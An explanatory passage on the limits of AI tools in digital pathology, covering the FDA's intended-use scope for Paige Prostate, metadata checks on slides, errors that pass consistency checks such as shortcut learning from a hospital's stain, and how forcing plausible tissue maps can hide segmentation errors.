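Regulators set a broader domain limit through a product's statement of intended use, which specifies the patients, specimens and conditions that the authorisation covers. One example is Paige Prostate, which Hart lists among the tools authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its original 2021 authorisation (FDA decision summary DEN200080) covers scanned prostate needle biopsies that have been fixed in formaldehyde, embedded in paraffin and stained with haematoxylin and eosin. The software marks one location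 that looks suspicious for cancer after the pathologist has reviewed the slide. The pathologist must still evaluate the whole slide and may not use the output as the primary diagnosis.

These limits reflect the evidence. In the validation study that Hart cites, 16 pathologists read 610 biopsies, and the tool reduced errors in detecting cancer by 70%. That result doesn't establish that the tool is reliable for a bladder biopsy, a differently stained slide or a pathologist who reads only the marked spot.

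Software can enforce some of the limits by checking the organ, stain and scanner recorded for each slide and refusing to run if they do not match, but this works only if the records are correct. The requirement that a pathologist review the whole slide first is much harder to enforce, because software can record that someone opened a slide but not how carefully they looked.

An intended-use statement also describes the specimen as a whole. A prostate needle biopsy with a stray fragment of bladder on the slide still meets the description, even though the fragment could cause a false alarm. Detecting foreign tissue is therefore a useful addition to checking the specimen site.

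### Errors that pass every check

Both DCIS and invasive carcinoma can occur in a breast specimen. If a network labels an invasive tumour "DCIS", the label fits the site and the heat map may well highlight the malignant cells. No rule about the breast can reveal the error, because telling the two apart requires examining the patient's duct wall.

A correct label can pass these checks just as easily when the reason for it is wrong. Suppose a network labels a prostate biopsy "cancer" because it recognises the stain of a hospital that treats many advanced tumours. If the patient does have cancer, the label matches the pathologist's diagnosis, the specimen and the clinical notes. The network could also avoid an evidence penalty, since the same stain colours the tumour inside the region the expert marked.

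Rules that force a network to output a possible tissue map can make its errors harder to notice. Suppose a network makes 100 errors, 20 of which produce an impossible map. Those 20 are the easiest for a person to spot. If software replaces these maps with ones that are possible but still wrong, the errors remain and look believable.

*Topology Optimization in Medical Image Segmentation with Fast Euler Characteristic* (2025) describes a design that could avoid this. The method first maps where an output breaks a rule about connected pieces and holes, and a second network then corrects those places. Developers could show the pathologist this map alongside the corrected result. A slide that needed many corrections may contain tissue the network handles badly, or a disease in which the rule does not hold.
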